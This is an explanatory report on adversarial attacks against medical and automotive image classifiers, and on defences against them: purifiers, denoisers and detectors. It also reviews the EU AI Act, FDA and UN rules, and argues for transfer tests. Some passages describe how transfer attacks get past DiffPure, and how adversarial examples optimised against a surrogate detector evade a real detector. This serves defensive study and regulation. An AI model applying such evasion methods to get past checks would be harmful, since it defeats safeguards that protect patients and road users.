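The number a_t lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, then removes the noise in many small steps. The added noise should obscure the perturbation, so that the model removes both. It also obscures fine detail, which the model has to fill in from what it learned in training. In a retinal photograph, that detail includes the smallest bleeds, so a developer would have to check that purification does not erase them.

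The purifier DiffPure had a strong record against white-box attacks, but transfer attacks got past it in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. The white-box attacks were probably poor, because an attacker with the target's weights could always ignore them and use a surrogate, and so should do at least as well as a transfer attacker. Computing gradients through DiffPure means working back through many randomised steps, which takes a great deal of memory and gives unreliable gradients.

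*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this explanation. Its attack computes the perturbation through a surrogate purifier, without using gradients from the target's purifier. With an ε of only 4/255, the resulting images also got past other purifiers of the same family. DiffPure visibly changed the images, but they still fooled the classifier. A company may therefore gain little by buying a different purifier than its competitors use if both belong to the same family.

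A purifier also has to suit the images it cleans. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 89.45% on CIFAR-10 but 69.0% with the same purifier on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten. Part of the drop may be because 100 classes are harder to tell apart. Scans differ from everyday photographs far more than these two collections differ from each other, so a hospital would probably need a purifier trained on its own kind of image.

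*Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) tested processing methods that take less computation than DiffPure: JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, blurring, and random resizing and padding. They protected poorly against transferred examples and lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper proposes training a model that answers correctly only after its operator adds a fixed pattern to the image. This model was slightly less robust than DiffPure but lost less accuracy on clean images.

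In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested whether a denoiser trained using one model could also protect another. They built perturbations for chest X-rays (Covid-19, pneumonia and no disease) on their own VGG-19 network and transferred them to COVID-Net, a public model. They then trained the denoiser to remove the perturbations' effect on VGG-19's output and put it in front of each model.

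| X-rays | VGG-19 (surrogate) | COVID-Net (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 87% |
| One-step attack | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked, then denoised | 82% | 33% |

The denoiser restored most of VGG-19's accuracy but halved COVID-Net's to 33%, which is what guessing would give with three equally common classes. Kansal and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. These were 0 for Covid-19, 0 for pneumonia and 0.5 for healthy lungs, which is what a model would score if it called every X-ray healthy. COVID-Net would have been safer without the defence, because the transfer attack had lowered its accuracy by only 23 percentage points and the denoiser, which had been trained for a different network, lowered it by another 31.

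### Detecting altered images

A detector only has to flag images that someone has probably altered, so that a person can look at them. It does not have to recover the right diagnosis.

The most encouraging medical results come from Ma and colleagues, who also tried to detect their own white-box attacks on eye, chest and skin classifiers. They trained a simple detector to separate attacked images from originals using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Its AUC was above 0.98 for all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A second method, which measures how close an image's features are to those of training images from the same class, scored above 0.99. Feature-based detectors trained on one attack detected the other three perfectly.

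On everyday photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that the features of medical images are simpler, so a distortion stands out more. The perturbations also shifted the classifier's attention from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The attacker in these tests did not try to evade the detector. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks aimed at the diseased area could produce features that look normal, which is close to what *LatAtk* later tried. They also tested only perturbations built on the classifier under attack. Perturbations from a surrogate may distort the features differently, and a detector not trained on them might perform better or worse.

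Yue, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection*, did attack their own detector. It adds random noise η to an image and measures how much the classifier's output probabilities p change:

$$S(x,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\big\|\,p(x) - p(x+\eta)\,\big\|_1$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise. The detector repeats the measurement at four strengths, using both the original and the smoothed probabilities, because attacks react differently. Against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.98.

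The researchers then trained a surrogate detector of the same design, using a different random seed and half of the defender's training images. They optimised adversarial examples to fool both the classifier and the surrogate. The AUC of the defender's detector fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and every example still fooled the classifier. When they put more weight on evading the surrogate, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning the defender's detector tended to score genuine images as more likely to be adversarial than altered ones.

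The surrogate detector shared the real one's design and some of its kind of data, which helped this attacker considerably. But the test shows that detectors can have the same weakness as the models they protect. Ma and colleagues report an AUC above 0.98 against an attacker who ignores the detector, but such a result is weak evidence that a detector would work against an attacker who builds a copy of it.

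Detectors also raise false alarms. When set to catch 95% of altered images, the detector of Yue and colleagues also flagged between 7.75% and 13.54% of genuine ones, depending on the attack. If altered scans are rare, nearly all the alarms in a hospital would be false, as with the radiologists who looked for fake mammograms. At these rates, a car camera that records 30 frames a second would set off more than two false alarms every second. Yue and colleagues say that their detector is not ready for safety-critical systems that need very low false-alarm rates. A hospital can set a flagged scan aside for a radiologist, but a moving car has to respond immediately.

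### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming adversarial examples. The relevant article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err.

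Article 15 does not specify an attack, a perturbation size or a passing score. It only requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Other parts of the Act require providers to document their risk management and to test the system against measures they define in advance. A provider therefore has to assess the risk and test the product, but can choose tests that involve no transferred adversarial examples. Article 15 also provides for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which could eventually make the requirement more specific.

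*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to ordinary changes, such as images that differ from the training data. Article 15 of the Act has one paragraph on resilience to errors and faults, which would cover a new hospital scanner that degrades a model's accuracy, and another on resilience to attacks, which would cover a computed perturbation. The paragraph on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario, in which the dermatologist is authorised to submit photographs. Courts might still count altering the photographs as unauthorised.

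The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

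Medical devices belong to this second group, in Section A of Annex I. Article 15 will therefore apply directly to diagnostic software that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most such software does. But a product already on the market on 2 August 2028 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date exempts later copies of the same model, so a company could sell an unprotected model for years. If regulators treated retraining as a significant change, the exemption might discourage companies from adding adversarial training.

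Article 15 could also be narrowed for medicine before it applies. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit particular duties, including those in Article 15, because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I. This would remove them from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later.

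During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements for such products into the product laws, but the Council wanted parallel duties and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association. The industry now hopes the revision of the medical device rules will make the change Parliament wanted. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements for AI devices and wants the Commission to write rules suited to them. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU.

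Type-approved road vehicles are already in Section B, so Article 15 does not bind their makers directly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU expect the vehicle laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", but give no date. Until then, no EU requirement for a car's perception software mentions adversarial examples, although most published physical attacks target this software.

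### American, UN and industry rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in its guidance on device cybersecurity that manufacturers submit a threat model, a security risk assessment and the results of security tests, including attempts to break in. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists "model evasion", another name for adversarial examples, among the threats that a manufacturer should consider. Guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The FDA leaves the choice of attack to the manufacturer, so a company could meet its expectations without running a transfer test.

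UN Regulation 155 is binding, and the EU and Japan apply it to new cars. Before an authority approves a type of vehicle, the carmaker must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to that type, and test whether its protections work. The regulation's list of threats concentrates on communication links, software updates and the vehicle's own data and code. An attacker who alters a road sign does not break into any of these. A carmaker could include altered signs in the risk assessment, but the regulation does not prescribe a test for them.

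The newer UN rules for automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities assess the whole vehicle rather than one network, examining the argument and checking it with audits, track tests and drives on public roads. Tests that include an altered sign could reveal a dangerous response to it, but ordinary drives would hardly ever do so because altered signs are so rare.

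ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an industry specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for a documented safety argument and evidence from tests that the developer chooses to suit the system. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and it sets no fixed test for the transfer of adversarial examples.

### The case for a transfer test

These rules all let the manufacturer decide which attacks to test against, so two companies can both report a robust product after very different tests. A required transfer test would make their claims easier to compare. It would also catch some failures that white-box tests miss, as the results for DiffPure show. The tester could build the perturbations on public networks without needing the product's weights, which companies are reluctant to hand over. Public networks are realistic surrogates in medicine because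 many products start from the same few networks.

Such a test does not need to be large. If none of 300 independently attacked images fools a product, the tester can be about 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below 1%. The result applies only to the attack, surrogates and kind of image used in the test.

A fixed test would quickly become outdated. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the strongest attacks transferred far better than the plain ten-step attack. A regulator who had written the ten-step attack into law would pass products that newer methods fool easily. Manufacturers would also know the attack in advance and could train on it, or tune a detector to recognise it, without making the product more resistant to other attacks.

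A fixed limit on ε would be unsuitable for cars because stickers and posters are not faint. A network's error rate also does not show what a car will do, as the simulated drives past altered stop signs showed. A vehicle test would need to count failed manoeuvres and use patterns optimised for the distances at which the car has to brake.

The better rule would standardise how companies report results but not which attacks they face. Every report would give the accuracy on unaltered images, the definition of success, and how closely the surrogates resemble the product. An independent laboratory would regularly replace the attacks and surrogates and keep the current ones secret until the test. Results from different years would be harder to compare, though the laboratory could keep one old attack as a baseline. Kerckhoffs' objection to secrecy applies less here than to a product's design, because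 a laboratory can replace a leaked surrogate in days.
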